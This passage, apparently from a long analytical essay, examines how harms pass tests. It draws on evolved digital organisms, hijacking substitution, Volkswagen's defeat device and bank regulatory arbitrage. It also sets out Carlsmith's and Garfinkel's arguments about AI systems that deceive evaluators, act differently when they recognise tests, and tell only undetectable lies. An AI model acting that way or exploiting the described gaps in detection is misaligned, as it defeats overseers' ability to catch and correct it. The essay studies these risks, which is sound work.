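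Carlsmith cites this case in a footnote as a rudimentary form of the deception during testing that he fears from AI. It is good evidence that a test can fail without any intention to deceive, since the organisms did not know they were being tested. It is much weaker evidence about planned deception, because each evasion became common only after the test had deleted many organisms that lacked it, and Ofria always had time to look for the next fix.

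Other cases in the collection show why the answer to the fourth question in the table is "only by accident". In one experiment, researchers evolved programs to produce a target output stored in text files, and scored each program by how closely its output matched. One program happened to delete the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and all the others. This is an extreme example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to fail once it becomes a target. A strategic agent could have foreseen that deleting the files would work.

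Lehman and colleagues chose their best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often evolution gets around a test. In their program-repair examples, the researchers eventually prevented this by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour.

### Selection among institutions

Organisations can come under selection too, even though the people in them make plans. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could cause humanity to lose control of its economy, culture and governments, even if no AI system tries to take over and nobody wants that result. As AI becomes better and cheaper than human labour, managers and officials come under pressure to remove people from decisions, and those who refuse eventually lose out to those who do not. For example, a company that insists on strict human oversight may make slower and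 worse decisions than its rivals.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how fast companies without human oversight could spread. Suppose that 1 per cent of companies have dropped oversight, and that the others are 5 per cent less likely to survive each year. The two groups would be equal in number after about 90 years, or after about 21 years if the disadvantage were 20 per cent. Selection through failure alone is therefore slow unless caution greatly reduces a company's chance of survival. But companies also copy one another, and a manager who expects to lose business may drop oversight before any cautious rival has failed.

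Kulveit and colleagues' argument involves foresight as well as selection. They expect companies that gain from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which might otherwise correct the harm. Their argument is a forecast, and its main uncertainty is whether removing human oversight will be profitable where oversight matters most. If courts and customers punish the resulting mistakes, selection could favour cautious companies instead.

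### Hijackers and metal detectors

Suppose an opponent has three ways to do harm, worth 10, 9 and 8 to them, and can use only one at a time. If the authorities block the best one, the opponent switches to the next and loses only 1. If they block the best two, the opponent loses 2. The opponent loses all 10 only if the authorities block all three.

The benefit of a correction therefore depends on the opponent's next-best option. If the second and third routes had been worth only 2 each, closing the first would have left the opponent 8 worse off. With the original numbers, the opponent should be willing to give up as much as 1 to keep the best route open, but as much as 10 to prevent a rule that would close all three, so a thorough correction gives a strategic opponent more reason to act against the corrector.

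Aircraft hijacking is one of the few cases in which researchers have measured this kind of switching. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) found that the authorities caught 15 per cent of the hijackers from 1968 within a year, but all of those from 1973 to 1976, while the number of hijackings fell substantially. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) also found fewer new attempts once metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. These measures were clearly a success if we count only hijackings.

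Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how different types of attack moved together and how each changed when a new policy came in. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations. Fortifying embassies similarly led to fewer sieges and more assassinations in the long run. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes Enders's finding as a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complicated operations such as kidnappings.

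A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention methods, summarises the result as about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The combined change was not statistically significant. The studies provide weaker confirmation than their number may suggest, because four of the five used data from the same two decades. The review also found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures of any kind, which Public Safety Canada took as a broader warning.

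Counting attacks also treats a kidnapping and the hijacking of a full airliner as equal, so metal detectors may have saved lives even if the total number of attacks did not fall. Many hijackers of the period were not terrorists and wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom. Metal detectors probably worked much better against these people, because those who wanted to reach Cuba could not easily do so by kidnapping someone instead. The figures show a reaction after the detectors arrived, but no action before then. It is natural to call this reaction strategic mainly because we know that people planned the attacks.

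### Risk analysis when an opponent chooses

Substitution is a problem for probabilistic risk assessment, the standard way of estimating danger. Engineers developed the method for systems such as nuclear reactors, and the US Department of Homeland Security applied it to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In its simplest form, risk is the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack succeeds, times the damage it would do.

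Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this formula suits earthquakes but not attackers, because an attacker may use estimates of where a strike is likely to choose a target. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two, because defenders will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker would then choose the third, and the attack ranked most likely would have a probability of zero.

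Their main example shows that secrecy does not solve the problem. An attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, and plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would save 900,000 people if that plan would otherwise have succeeded, or lightly against both, which would save 800,000 whichever plan the attacker used. Under a standard analysis, the defender expects plan B and puts all the protection there, which saves an expected 540,000 lives.

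Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker uses A. Protecting only against B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. The defender has the same information as before, but the best decision has changed because the attacker can learn whether B will work.

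Past data can mislead in the same way. In another of their invented examples, type B attacks worked about twice as well as type A attacks for both groups of attackers. Elite attackers succeeded 91 per cent of the time with B and 50 per cent with A, while ordinary attackers succeeded 10 per cent of the time with B and 5 per cent with A. Yet the overall success rate was 46 per cent for A and only 11 per cent for B, because elite attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks. A defender who relied on the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A and push attackers towards the method that works better. This is related to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that patterns in past data may not hold once a policy changes people's behaviour.

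Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that work reasonably well across the range of what an attacker might know, and spending more on *resilience*, the ability of a system to keep working or recover after an attack. The risk analyst Barry Ezell, whose work they had criticised, replied that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account and that toy examples might not scale up to real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The second point is logically sound, but it does not show how often the standard formula goes wrong in practice.

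A different reply accepts most of the criticism but still uses probabilities. In *adversarial risk analysis*, described in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020), the defender tries to predict the attack by working through the attacker's decision. The defender writes down what the attacker might want, believe and be able to do, and assigns a probability distribution to everything uncertain. A computer then draws many possible attackers from these distributions and works out the best attack for each. The share of simulated attackers who choose an attack becomes its estimated probability, and the defender picks the defence that does best against the whole mixture.

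For Brown and Cox's two plans, let *q* be the defender's probability that the attacker can research plan B. Protecting only against B saves 540,000 lives either way. Protecting against both plans saves 576,000 if the attacker can do the research and 480,000 if not, or 480,000 + 96,000*q* on average. Splitting the protection saves more lives on average when *q* is above 62.5 per cent. Brown and Cox prefer a cautious method that minimises the worst expected loss. This method would split the protection whatever *q* was, because the expected loss could reach 180,000 lives with protection against B alone but only 144,000 with protection against both.

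Game theory, the older approach to such problems, usually assumes that opponents know each other's beliefs and calculate perfectly. Banks and colleagues drop those assumptions, but their method needs a good model of how the opponent thinks. They call doubt about this *concept uncertainty*. For example, the defender may not know whether the attacker is optimising carefully or following a rule of thumb. The defender must also decide how many steps of "she thinks that I think" to include. Experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond two, which limits how much the defender has to model when the opponent is human.

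### Where influence-seeking AI belongs

In Christiano's account, training can favour influence-seeking without anyone planning it, so an influence-seeking system could begin as a selection-driven harm. Carlsmith likewise thinks alignment is especially hard when developers search for systems that meet external criteria without deeply understanding those systems or directly controlling their objectives.

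The formula fits AI training only loosely, because developers mostly adjust one network in small steps instead of breeding a population. The shared problem is that developers can train away only the faults they detect. If each round removes 99 per cent of the detectable faults and none of the undetectable ones, the undetectable ones make up a growing share of what is left. Developers have options that doctors lack, such as returning to a copy of the model saved before a bad round of training.

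A system that arose in this way could later become strategic. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced people, who plan. A system that could predict how its developers would react to bad behaviour would not need to fail a test to learn how to pass it. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to make fewer mistakes that lead to detection as they get better at predicting consequences, but he adds that people may also get better at detecting them. Experiments can test whether any existing model has reached this point.

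The change would be hard to see in test scores. Suppose a model misbehaves in one test out of ten thousand. If its faults are passive and the tests resemble ordinary use, that rate is a fair forecast of how often it will misbehave after release. If selection produced the faults, the rate may be too low, because training has already removed the kinds of misbehaviour the tests can reveal. If the model can tell a test from real use and has a reason to behave differently, the rate describes only its behaviour when it thinks someone is testing it. Carlsmith points out that developers cannot easily remove every clue that a model is being tested, because a deployed system has more influence on the world than one in training, and a sophisticated system might recognise that difference.

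## How a harm can pass its tests and persist

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test for years while emitting far more pollution on the road. The correction loop appeared to be working, because regulators had set a limit, the company had tested its cars against it, and the cars had met it.

### Software that recognised the test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and lung disease. An American carmaker or importer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a new model. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Department of Justice, applicants had to submit results from published test procedures and to describe and justify any device that could turn down the emission controls. The law banned *defeat devices*, which weaken the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such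 as protecting the engine from damage.

In the official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed, public schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers could therefore write software that recognised the test, ran the emission controls fully during it, and ran them much less the rest of the time. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* traces the scheme to 2006. Stricter limits were about to take effect, and the engineers had realised that they could not build a diesel that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers.

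The engineers later improved the cheat. Some cars developed hardware faults around 2012, and the engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and to use the angle of the steering wheel as another sign of a test. The company installed these changes in existing cars through a software update. It told regulators and customers that the update improved durability and emissions, but the update also made the harm harder to detect.

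About 590,000 of the cars reached American buyers. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, those with 2-litre engines emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the limit, and those with 3-litre engines at up to nine times. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the software was in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

Nobody can identify the people who died, so researchers estimate the number of deaths by modelling how the pollution spread and who breathed it. In *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015) estimated about 59 early deaths in the United States by 2015. In *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles in Germany*, Chossière, Malina and colleagues (2017) estimated 1,200 early deaths across Europe from the affected cars sold in Germany alone.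 No hospital could have traced these deaths to a brand of car. Regulators therefore depended on emissions measurements to detect the harm, and Volkswagen had learned to control the official measurement.

### How road tests exposed it

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out how European-designed diesels performed on American roads. The engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, puts the award at about $69,000, roughly a third of the proposed budget, and says "serendipity played a major role".

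For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three diesel cars over five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third mostly stayed within the limit but emitted about ten times as much as allowed on hills. They did not name the models, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst as Volkswagens.

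Those two cars had passed the standard test in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state regulator. The worse one emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre there, about half the limit. On the road it emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much.

Faults and cold engines seemed unlikely to explain the excess emissions, because none of the cars showed a fault code and the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. Still, the results could not prove fraud. Thompson and colleagues suggested a technical reason for some of the excess in one car and warned against drawing general conclusions from three vehicles.

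After road measurements exposed the discrepancy, regulators spent about 18 months asking Volkswagen to explain it. Employees responded with data and presentations that blamed innocent mechanical problems. The company admitted the truth only when it faced losing sales. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the admission came in September 2015, after the regulators had made clear that they would not certify the 2016 diesels without an explanation.

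Repairs took even longer. The EPA approved the first modifications in January 2017, rejected one proposal that September and was still approving others in July 2018.

### An earlier round with truck engines

Regulators had already seen this kind of cheating in 1998, when seven manufacturers of heavy-duty diesel engines, with 95 per cent of the American market, settled similar charges. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) says software in about 1.3 million engines turned down the emission controls on the highway, where the engines emitted up to three times the limit. The excess in 1998 alone was 1.3 million tons of nitrogen oxides, or 6 per cent of all such emissions from American cars, trucks and industry. The companies agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including an $83.4 million penalty.

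The engine makers denied breaking the law. In Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers*, EPA Administrator Carol Browner accused them of programming the engines to distinguish a test from the road. But the official test lasted only 20 minutes and, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, simulated stop-and-go city driving. An engine that saved fuel at steady highway speeds could therefore pass without being able to recognise the test.

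Testers can close a gap of that kind by adding the missing conditions, and the settlement did require supplementary tests. Volkswagen's software was harder to counter, because a longer or more varied laboratory schedule would have helped only until the engineers learned to recognise that schedule too.

### What road testing achieved

By 2011, new heavy-duty diesel engines in the United States were tested in real-world use as well as in the laboratory (Music 2011, *Comparison of a Work-Based Window Method to NTE Method*). EPA's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* shows that manufacturers ran some of the in-use tests themselves. Car certification still relied on published laboratory procedures. Regulators had seen software that defeats a test in the 1998 case, yet Volkswagen began selling cars with such software about ten years later.

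The 1998 settlement did not end the problem among engine makers either. Cummins, one of the seven companies, agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.675 billion penalty over alleged defeat devices in about 630,000 pickup trucks, without admitting wrongdoing. Trucks can also pollute more than intended without any cheating. The California Energy Commission's *In-Use Emissions Testing and Activity Profiles for On-Road Heavy-Duty Vehicles* reports that vehicles in use sometimes emit more nitrogen oxides than their design allows.

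Car testing changed more after Volkswagen was exposed. On 25 September 2015 the EPA announced that it would also screen cars for defeat devices. On 2 November it accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in some 3-litre cars as well, and the company then admitted that all its American 3-litre diesels since 2009 had one. The later settlement required Volkswagen to test its own cars with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the cheating.

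European officials had begun work on road testing before the scandal. ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European data to compare 15 diesel cars over more than 6,400 kilometres. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a group already helping the European Commission add an on-road test to its rules. The European Union (EU) made this test compulsory for new car models from September 2017, at first allowing them 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Roadside measurements have since shown much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rules than from those approved shortly before.

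But road tests are less precise than laboratory tests. For the less polluting of the two Volkswagens, the standard deviation of three laboratory results was about an eighth of their average. When Thompson and colleagues drove the same car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, its emissions averaged six times the limit, with a standard deviation of about 80 per cent of the average. The car sometimes met the limit on flat roads under cruise control. The laboratory test followed a fixed schedule, which made results easy to compare but also made the test easy to recognise.

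Another option is to inspect the software directly. After the scandal, computer scientists analysed about 900 versions of engine-control software and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, which spanned eight years. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that laboratory tests on rollers were no longer enough. Outsiders still struggle to detect such devices because they are buried in complex code, according to ICCT's *VW defeat devices*, which offers a method based on testing the vehicles instead. Road testing has made one kind of cheating much harder, but ICCT (2020) listed undiscovered defeat devices among the unknowns about American vehicles.

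### Why a good record can mislead

When a test result tracks a harm, a stricter limit reduces the harm. Volkswagen broke this connection by giving its cars a separate test mode. If the EPA had halved the emissions limit, the company could have adjusted only that mode, and the official figures would have shown a 50 per cent improvement while emissions on the road stayed the same.

Simply counting failures doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose that 20 out of 100 products have a dangerous fault and a test catches 90 per cent of faulty products. It will catch 18 and miss 2. A year later, the same test on 100 new products catches only 9. This could have happened in two ways:

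| | Makers fixed half the faults | Half the faulty products evade the test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty products | 10 | 20 |
| Caught by the test | 9 | 9 |
| Products that pass | 91 | 91 |
| Faulty products among those that pass | 1 | 11 |

The test records are identical, but the second case leaves eleven times as many dangerous products in use. Repeating the test would not help, because the products that evaded it would do so again. Detecting them would require a measurement that the evasion was not designed for, such as the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. Ofria needed one too when his digital organisms "played dead" in a separate test environment.

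### Garfinkel and Carlsmith on warning shots

A *warning shot* is an early, survivable failure that shows a larger danger. Ben Garfinkel argued in a 2020 interview that gradual progress in AI should produce such failures if misalignment is a serious problem. Developers would see systems pursue the wrong goals, or behave well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones, while the consequences were still manageable. He expected developers to then stop building systems that kept failing this way, and to have time to look for solutions. At the time, he knew of no examples of such failures.

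Carlsmith accepts part of this. He expects weaker systems to misbehave more often in situations where people can catch and correct them, and he thinks developers may try to provoke such behaviour under controlled conditions. If early systems lied, broke out of a contained environment or took resources without permission, he would treat it as important evidence that training methods were failing. He would prefer this evidence to come early, when the systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to respond.

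He doubts, however, that warning shots would be enough. A more capable system can better predict which behaviour people are looking for and which attempts to gain power they would detect. Warning shots could therefore become rarer even if the system's objectives were no better. People might then conclude that they had solved the problem, or that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence and disappeared as the systems became smarter. The table above shows why a fall in the number of failures could not establish that the objectives had improved.

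His other concern is that a correction might remove only the visible behaviour. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect, because a system that tells only undetectable lies would avoid penalties just as well as one that never lies. Training might also reveal to the system which lies people can detect. Volkswagen faced a similar incentive, because regulators could penalise only the high emissions that they measured in the test.

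Penalties can discourage lies even when developers are unlikely to catch them. Suppose that a system gains 1 point from each lie and loses 20 points each time it is caught. It benefits from lying only if the chance of detection is below 5 per cent. If every lie carried a 10 per cent chance, the system would do better to be honest, even though most lies would succeed. But if developers always caught half the lies and never caught the other half, and the system could tell which were which, it could safely tell the undetectable ones. The average detection rate matters less than whether the system can predict where detection will fail. Unpredictable checks are therefore useful, as long as the system does not learn to anticipate them.

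Even when people recognise a danger, they may not act on it. Carlsmith compares misaligned AI to climate change, which was still worsening decades after scientists reached a consensus. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace. Even so, some developers may carry on because they think the risk is small or fear losing to a competitor. But Carlsmith also notes, crediting Garfinkel, that people can make some decisions quickly, such as recalling a product.

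### Whether weak systems will try and fail first

Garfinkel's argument requires a period in which AI systems are capable enough to misbehave in a revealing way but not to hide it. That period must last long enough for people to notice the failures and understand that more capable systems could have the same fault. They must then correct the cause, or refuse to deploy more capable systems until they can. Gradual progress makes all this easier but does not guarantee any of it.

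Carlsmith's argument holds only if some systems have objectives that give them a reason to behave well now to gain influence later, and those objectives survive the training that removes visible failures. The systems must also improve at predicting when they would be caught faster than people improve at detecting misbehaviour.

Both could be right about weak systems. Carlsmith expects less sophisticated systems to make crude attempts at deception, which he compares to children's lies that adults easily spot. He doubts that catching these would prepare people to catch much more capable systems. Developers who had corrected many simple lies might become overconfident, and a deceptive system would have a reason to encourage that overconfidence.

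The history of emissions cheating partly supports each side. Regulators caught early cases, including one that led to a 1995 settlement with General Motors involving half a million Cadillacs, and they made truck tests harder to evade after 1998, but those warnings did not stop Volkswagen. Its engineers already understood the test and knew what would happen if the cars failed it, so they could evade it without first failing publicly.

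An AI system could reach a comparable stage after few public failures. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that a system's understanding of the benefits of power may be closely related to its understanding of the consequences of getting caught. If both appeared at about the same time, the system might misbehave openly only briefly or not at all, even if AI capabilities in general improved gradually. If they appeared years apart, Garfinkel's expectation would be much more likely to be right. Researchers can now examine the timing using the incidents of 2026 and measurements of *evaluation awareness*, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested.

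## How finance routes around its rules

Banks have often defeated safety rules legally, by rearranging their business so that a lighter rule applied, whereas Volkswagen broke the law when it programmed its cars to recognise the emissions test. Economists have studied this behaviour by banks for decades, and their work explains why a new rule can achieve much less than one would expect from earlier data.

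### The Lucas critique

In the 1960s, many economists believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. The two had tended to move in opposite directions, a pattern known as the Phillips curve, and large statistical models of the economy implied that this trade-off was permanent. In an argument now known as the *Lucas critique*, the economist Robert Lucas wrote in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these models could not show whether the trade-off was permanent, however well they forecast the next few months. Their equations described what people had done under past policies. People's best decisions depend on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes what they decide, and the old equations stop being true.

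Lucas worked through the example with output instead of unemployment, but the two are closely linked because firms need more workers to produce more. In his model, each seller sees the price of its own product rise and has to guess why. If customers want more of that product in particular, it pays to produce more. If all prices are rising together, it does not. Sellers therefore expand only when inflation is higher than they expected:

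y = y\* + a(π − πᵉ)

Here y is output, y\* is its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and *a* is a positive number. Output is in logarithms, so small differences are roughly percentages.

If inflation has varied around an average of 2 per cent for years, people expect 2 per cent. An economist who plots output against inflation will then find a stable upward line with slope *a*. If *a* is 0.5, years with 4 per cent inflation have output about 1 per cent above normal. A government that trusts this line might aim for 4 per cent inflation every year, hoping to keep output 1 per cent higher. But once people expect 4 per cent, the equation gives:

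y = y\* + 0.5(4 − 4) = y\*

The extra output has disappeared and inflation has doubled. The same thing happens with unemployment, given by u = u\* − b(π − πᵉ). It falls below its normal rate u\* only while inflation is higher than people expected.

The slope can also change. In Lucas's model, *a* equals β·τ²/(τ² + σ²), where β is how strongly sellers respond to a price rise they believe is specific to their product, τ² measures how much individual prices move relative to one another, and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two variances are equal, *a* is β/2. If erratic policy then triples σ², *a* falls to β/4, and even a genuine surprise raises output by only half as much as before, because sellers have learned that a higher price usually means general inflation.

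A more elaborate analysis of the old data would not solve the problem. Lucas showed that if inflation tends to persist from one period to the next, the standard method finds a long-run trade-off of a(1 − ρ), where ρ is the degree of persistence, even though the true long-run trade-off is zero.

People's reactions can also make a policy's effect larger than forecast. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as if companies expected it to be permanent. Companies that expect the credit to end soon have a reason to invest while they can. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large, though he thought a more realistic model of investment delays would reduce this somewhat.

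He thought that if a government announced a rule and people understood it, economists had some hope of forecasting the response from how people behaved under earlier rules. He was much more pessimistic about improvised policies. He also accepted that a model that was useless for judging a new policy could still make good short-term forecasts.

Marginal Revolution's *Financial Regulation and AI* (2026) describes a machine-learning model trained on the holdings of investment funds and other non-bank institutions that hold nearly $40 trillion. The model forecasts their trades much better than existing methods, even in crises. By Lucas's argument, a regulator still could not infer from this accuracy alone how the same institutions would trade under a new rule.

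### Goodhart's law and Kane's cycle

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, reached a similar conclusion in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* holds that a reliable pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the pattern can be real and still depend on the institutions that existed when the data was collected.

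A measure can fail this way even without an opponent. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways that relying heavily on a measure can go wrong. For example, a regulator who picks the banks with the best safety scores will pick some that were merely lucky, even if no banker has manipulated the scores. Manipulation adds another problem, because the banks with the most to hide have the strongest reason to inflate their scores.

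In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (2011), the economist Edward Kane describes a cycle in which regulation is followed by avoidance and lobbying, and then by re-regulation, which starts the cycle again. American limits on the interest that banks could pay on deposits are a well-known case. When market interest rates rose in the 1970s, savers moved their money into money-market funds, which the limits did not cover. Congress phased out most of the limits starting in 1980.

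In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), Kane also proposed that bank managers adapt better than the agencies that supervise them. When technology and markets change quickly, banks respond sooner and regulators respond later, until innovation can overwhelm the traditional rules. On this view, avoidance is worst during rapid change, when people most want new rules.

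### How a risk weight saves capital

Bank regulators try to limit failures mainly by requiring *capital*, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Under Basel I, the international standard of 1988, a bank had to have capital worth at least 8 per cent of its *risk-weighted assets*. Regulators gave each type of asset a weight, so that safer assets would need less capital.

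An ordinary $100 loan had a weight of 100 per cent and needed $8 of capital. A $100 asset with a weight of 20 per cent counted as only $20, so it needed $1.60. A bank with $8 of capital could therefore hold $100 of the first kind or $500 of the second. This was sensible if the second kind was much safer. But if both kinds lost 2 per cent of their value, a bank holding the first would lose $2 and survive, while a bank holding the second would lose $10 and fail.

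This creates an opportunity for *regulatory arbitrage*, which means rearranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while the risk stays much the same. A bank that can turn a full-weight loan into one weighted at 20 per cent frees $6.40 of capital without reducing the risk.

### The conduits

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, examined an arrangement of this kind that grew to $1.3 trillion. Before 2007, many large banks sponsored *conduits*, separate companies that held assets outside the bank's balance sheet. A conduit bought loans and securities due in three to five years and funded them by selling *asset-backed commercial paper*, debt usually due within 30 days, so it had to keep selling new paper to pay off the old. The buyers were mainly money-market funds that wanted something very safe, so the sponsoring bank gave them a guarantee.

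The capital a bank had to hold depended on the type of guarantee it gave. With a *credit guarantee*, the bank promised to pay whatever happened to the assets, and regulators required as much capital as if it had kept the assets itself. With a *liquidity guarantee*, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators assumed this covered a temporary shortage of buyers, not bad loans, so until 2004 they required no capital for it in the United States and most of Europe.

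Banks then defined default so that a liquidity guarantee protected investors almost as well as a credit guarantee. An asset typically counted as in default only once its credit rating fell below investment grade or late payments passed a set level. Either usually took time, but half of the paper fell due within 28 days. Investors who saw trouble coming could stop buying new paper and collect from the bank before the default. For $100 of ordinary loans, a bank needed $8 of capital if it kept them or gave a credit guarantee, and none if it gave a liquidity guarantee, although its risk was nearly the same.

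Regulators had a chance to close this gap after the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debt in similar vehicles. The American accounting standards board moved to put conduits back on the banks' balance sheets, and growth in the market stalled. But in July 2004, bank regulators let banks ignore this change when calculating their capital requirements. For liquidity guarantees, banks needed only $0.80 of capital for each $100 guaranteed, a tenth of the requirement for ordinary loans. Growth resumed, and asset-backed commercial paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

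American banks also had to pass a leverage test, which compared capital with total assets and ignored risk weights. They avoided it through an accounting exemption that let a bank leave a conduit off its balance sheet if somebody else bought the conduit's *expected loss*, the probability of default times the loss in a default. Defaults had been rare, so the expected loss was tiny. The notes that transferred it amounted to 0.1 per cent of conduit assets, by one estimate. A bank could sell this small risk, keep nearly all the losses from a severe downturn, and pass both tests.

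Acharya and colleagues tested whether banks used conduits to save capital, using data on 126 American and European banks with assets above $50 billion. They measured each bank's conduits relative to its equity (the shareholders' stake) from 2000 to 2006. When a bank's equity fell relative to its total assets by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its liquidity-guaranteed conduits grew by 10.4 per cent of equity, or about 40 per cent of the average level. Conduits with credit guarantees, which saved no capital, showed no such relationship. This makes it unlikely that weaker banks favoured conduits for some other reason.

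The official capital ratio, by contrast, barely predicted which banks used conduits. We would expect this from Goodhart's law, because the conduits made the official ratio look healthier. Between 2000 and 2006, the banks' total assets rose from 1.8 to 2.2 times their risk-weighted assets.

On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits had to pay for overnight borrowing rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Money-market funds stopped renewing the conduits' commercial paper, and by December the market for that paper had shrunk to $833 billion.

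The banks bore most of the loss. All investors with liquidity guarantees got their money back, and only 2.5 per cent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value. The public bore some of the cost too, as when a state-owned bank led the rescue of the German lender IKB in the summer of 2007. IKB's largest conduit had sold $16.7 billion of paper.

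The rule depended on the legal form of a guarantee, and the banks changed that form without moving the risk. Spain and Portugal required the same capital whether a bank held assets itself or through a conduit, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and Spain's savings banks later needed a rescue after losses on property loans. Still, both countries' regulators blocked this route with a simple rule while other countries left it open.

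### Banks that measured their own risk

The Basel II standard, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to make risk weights more accurate. With a supervisor's approval, larger banks could use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans, and these estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. But this meant a bank could hold less capital by making its loans look safer than they were.

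Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual loans in Germany to test whether banks did this. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so some of a bank's loans came under its own models while others were still under the standard rules. They could even compare loans to the same company in the same year, according to their Cato Institute brief on an earlier version of the study.

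Banks reported a lower probability of default for the loans under their own models, but more of those loans defaulted. Behn and colleagues found in their 2016 working paper that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the true default rates. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk they were not reporting and that the gap was probably not an innocent modelling error. The pattern lasted until the data ended in 2012. The published article adds that banks under-reported more when they had more to gain. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that did not.

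Trading provides a quicker check than lending, because losses show up within days. Banks report a *value at risk*, a loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. An accurate model should average about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, whether the bank is cautious or reckless, because a reckless bank should report a larger value at risk.

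Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter over the whole period, close to what accurate models would produce, but the average rose from 0.09 in 2002 to 2006 to 1.52 in 2007 to 2009.

Some of this was surely because markets became more volatile. To separate that from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and allowed for conditions that affected all banks in a given quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, about twice the overall average. So banks understated their risk more when they had less capital to absorb losses.

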